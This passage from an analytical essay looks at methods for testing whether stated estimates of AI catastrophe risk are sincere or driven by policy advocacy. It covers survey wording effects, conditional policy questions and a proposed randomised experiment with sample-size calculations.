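The truth serum does not correct sincere mistakes. In one experiment, 54% of people paid according to the truth serum claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", which does not exist but resembles "interjection". A p(doom) produced by motivated reasoning is also sincere, so people paid this way would still report it.

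Exaggeration can score well if enough people do it. Among the participants who earned only the 10 cents, claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored an average of 0.23, compared with 0.08 for admitting ignorance, because more people exaggerated than participants had predicted. If a community unexpectedly inflated its estimates of AI risk, the inflated answer could be "surprisingly common" in the same way. Weaver and Prelec also acknowledge that the theory assumes everyone starts from a common prior, which seems unlikely for rival camps in the AI debate.

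### Short-term questions that bear on the long-term one

Questions that resolve within a few years can be scored against the facts, which avoids shared bias. They help only if their answers should change someone's estimate of a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore rated questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief, and by their value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should change the gap between two people's beliefs.

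They give the example of a concerned participant who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it does not. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. With a quadratic score, the participant's expected penalty is now 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188. Learning whether the event happens would cut it by about 0.009, or 5% of the reduction that would come from knowing the whole future.

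Although the gain is only 5%, the three numbers can also be used to test sincerity. A researcher can record them in advance, pay for accuracy on the 20%, and ask the person again in 2030. If the event has happened and the person still says 25%, they should be able to name some other development that raised their estimate by nearly 19 points. The same test applies to a sceptic whose estimate doesn't rise as they said it would.

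An advocate can escape the test by claiming that nothing before 2030 would change their mind, but that claim is at least public, so others can judge it. The list of questions also has to come from both sides. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power, so resolving one group's uncertainties would often not change the other group's views. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring here too, by paying people to predict which questions others will judge most informative.

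### Asking about risk with and without a policy

An overall p(doom) includes a guess about what governments will do. Asking for the risk with and without a named policy removes that guess, but the obvious wording, which asks how high the risk would be if the policy were adopted, is misleading. Karger and colleagues point out that a forecaster convinced that masks save lives might still predict more deaths if a government mandates them, because governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying.

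An invented example shows how large the error can be for AI. Suppose that licensing halves the risk whatever happens, and that governments mostly adopt it if AI proves alarming:

| | AI proves alarming (30% chance) | AI proves reassuring (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without licensing | 40% | 2% |
| Catastrophe with licensing | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that governments adopt licensing | 80% | 10% |

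A forecaster who believes all this should put the probability of catastrophe at 15.7% "if governments adopt licensing" and 5.3% "if governments do not adopt licensing". The first figure is higher because licensing would be a sign that AI had proved alarming. Licensing therefore appears to triple the risk, even though the forecaster thinks it halves the risk.

Karger and colleagues' remedy is to ask about a policy that takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. The forecaster then puts the risk at 6.7%. Comparing this with the forecaster's ordinary estimate of 8.5% would still understate the effect of licensing, because that estimate already accounts for licensing that governments would adopt later, when it is most needed. The right comparison is with a world that never adopts licensing, where the risk is 13.4%.

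The policy also needs a precise definition, because respondents who interpret "licensing" differently will give different answers even if they agree about AI. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, on 12 June 2026, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

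Conditional questions let respondents advocate for or against a policy through their answers. A supporter of licensing can overstate the risk without licensing and understate the risk with it, and an opponent can report that licensing makes no difference.

#### Checking the parts against the preference

A researcher can also ask separately for each term in the threshold formula: the probability of catastrophe p, the loss L, the share r of the risk that a measure would remove, and the measure's cost C. The researcher can then compare the policy these answers imply with the one the respondent wants.

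Suppose someone puts p at 40% but opposes a reporting rule that, by their own figures for L, r and C, is worth having whenever p is above 0.5%. Either they don't believe the 40%, or they oppose the rule for a reason outside the formula, such as a dislike of giving the state more power. Asking about several measures helps to separate these possibilities, because p should stay the same while r and C vary. For example, someone who dislikes state power may still back a rule that a private body would run.

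Small contradictions are weak evidence. If each of the four answers is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the ratio of benefit to cost is typically wrong by a factor of four. The gap between 40% and 0.5% is a factor of 80, which is far too large for such errors to explain. If the same person opposed a measure with a threshold of 10%, the gap would be a factor of four, which such errors could explain.

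Consistency also doesn't show which way a person reasoned, because someone who began by wanting licences can choose four numbers that justify them. This is harder to do if the questionnaire asks for p and L before it mentions any policy.

### Order, audience and the other side's case

Randomising the order of the questions turns this last precaution into an experiment. Half of the respondents estimate the risk first, and the other half first say what they want done about AI. If supporters of restrictions give higher probabilities when they state their policy view first, and opponents give lower ones, the policy view has affected the stated probability. If people's policy views fit their estimates more closely when the estimate comes first, the estimate has affected the policy view. Both effects could occur in the same survey.

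A null result among experts would be hard to interpret, because question order can have little influence on people who settled both answers years ago. That may be why the order made so little difference to the labour economists whom Fuchs and colleagues surveyed in 1996.

Anonymity makes b smaller, as the arithmetic above shows, and researchers could measure the effect by telling a random half of an expert panel that their answers will appear under their names and promising the other half anonymity. If named supporters of a pause gave higher numbers than anonymous ones, and named opponents gave lower numbers, the differences would measure how far each side adjusts its estimates for an audience. Each expert would give only one number, so nobody could hide an adjustment by repeating their public figure in private. But years of public argument may have changed what an expert believes, and answering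 anonymously once won't reverse that change.

Researchers can also require people to state the other side's case, as in the adversarial collaboration, and ask members of that side whether the summary is fair. This tests whether people disagree because they do not understand the opposing argument. It cannot rule out motive, since a skilled advocate can also state the opposing case.

### How much the wording matters

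AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers show that answers can shift even when no policy is mentioned. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, journal report).

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists three versions of the main question, which went to different random groups. The broadest asked for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, whatever the cause or date. Another asked only about such an outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third asked only about the next 100 years. Both narrower events are part of the broad one, so they cannot be more likely. Yet the broad question had a median of 5%, and one of the narrower ones had a median of 10%. People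 may find a catastrophe more believable when the question supplies a cause or a date. But the medians exaggerate the difference, because most people answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% if a few respondents answer differently.

Wording had larger effects on forecasts of when AI would overtake humans. When Grace and colleagues named probabilities and asked for years, respondents forecast a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 17 years. When they named years and asked for probabilities, the forecast was 34 years. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116. The two dates should be close, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. However, the question about tasks also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

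Critics have suggested that researchers write 5% when they mean something tiny. Their evidence is that members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers wrote about their concerns in their own words. Existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns, and only 3% named it as their greatest worry. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But a campaigner on either side could accurately quote whichever survey suits them.

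None of these differences needs a political explanation, so a gap between two surveys is poor evidence that anyone's policy preferences are at work. The best protection is to ask several randomly assigned versions and publish them all, as AI Impacts does. (It ran another edition in 2024, but had not published the results by October 2025.)

The organisers of the Harvard event added the words "largely unimpeded" to the AI Impacts question, which made it a conditional forecast. A person who expects strict controls could therefore honestly give a much higher answer to the new version than to the original. The added words may also hint that somebody ought to intervene. A survey could separate the effect of this hint from that of the legitimate change in meaning by giving each version to half of its respondents and also asking how likely intervention was.

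Who answers a survey can matter as much as what it asks. AI Impacts' 2023 survey invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on extinction would have no special reason to accept or refuse. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. Few of them can have had a policy position to defend, so this is evidence that advocacy did not produce the survey's median. It is weaker evidence about the high estimates, because a median gives little information about the top of the range.

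### An experiment on the remedy

The methods so far either reduce an advocate's incentive or look for signs of it. A direct test of the policy-first claim would change the policy and leave the evidence alone, as Campbell and Kay did for climate change, but with many more people:

1. Some weeks in advance, ask participants about government regulation, among questions on other subjects. Ask also how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2050 if governments adopt no new rules.
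2. Give everyone the same page of evidence about the danger.
3. Add, at random, either a proposal for state licensing of powerful AI models or a proposal for standards run by the industry. Match the two for length, pictures, promised effectiveness and author.
4. Repeat the question about catastrophe, with the same assumption of no new rules.

Because of the assumption in the question, nobody has to guess whether the remedy will be adopted or will work. Using the same author for both remedies makes readers less likely to distrust the warning because they distrust the person proposing the solution. It does not remove that risk, since a call for licences may itself make an author seem partisan.

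For each group, the effect of licensing relative to industry standards is the average change in estimates after reading about licensing minus the average change after reading about industry standards. The result to look for is the interaction, which is this difference for supporters minus the same difference for opponents. If opponents' average change is 5 points lower with licensing than with industry standards, and supporters' is the same with both, the interaction is 0 − (−5) = 5 points.

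Four averages go into this figure, one for each combination of attitude and remedy. With n people in each of these cells and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ has to be 2.8 standard errors, so

n = (2.8 × 2σ / δ)².

If changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 5-point interaction takes (2.8 × 60 / 5)² ≈ 1,130 people per cell, or about 4,500 in all. Five points is a sixth of a standard deviation, less than half the interaction that Kahan and colleagues found when they measured trust in a climate article. Detecting an interaction of 2.5 points would take about 18,000 people.

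Three additions to the experiment would help distinguish between the explanations. A group that reads the evidence with no remedy would show whether an unwelcome remedy lowers estimates or a welcome one raises them. Giving a more alarming version of the evidence to randomly chosen participants in each remedy group would test whether changed estimates change support for a burdensome measure such as a treaty. Finally, participants could forecast the result of an AI safety test due within a year, with half of them paid for accuracy.

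| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The remedy makes little difference. More alarming evidence raises estimates, and support for the treaty rises among people whose estimates cross its threshold. | Risk-first |
| People give lower estimates with a remedy they dislike than with no remedy. | Solution aversion |
| People rate the same evidence as stronger when it comes with a remedy they favour, and the remedy still affects their forecasts when accuracy pays. | Motivated reasoning |
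| Supporters of regulation give higher estimates than opponents whatever the remedy. More alarming evidence raises estimates but not support for the treaty. | Common cause |
| The remedy affects unpaid forecasts of the safety test but not paid ones. | Insincere report |

More than one row could be true. Solution aversion and motivated reasoning would be especially hard to separate, since disliking a remedy may affect people's beliefs by making them read the evidence more critically. The common-cause row also needs care, because support for a treaty may stay the same simply because few participants were near the level of risk at which they would support one. The researcher should therefore ask participants beforehand what level of risk would justify a treaty.

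With 1,130 people per cell, a null result would be informative. The 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so an estimated interaction of exactly zero would rule out any effect much larger than that. The result would apply only to people who had just read one page about one remedy. Opponents of regulation may also be hard to find. About 90% of Germans wanted legal requirements for AI, so a researcher there would have to recruit opponents deliberately or ask about stricter rules.

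There are too few people whose estimates make the news for any experiment, but there are enough AI researchers in general. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents. A future edition of that size that included the basic experiment could detect an interaction of about 6.4 points, if supporters and opponents of regulation were equally numerous.
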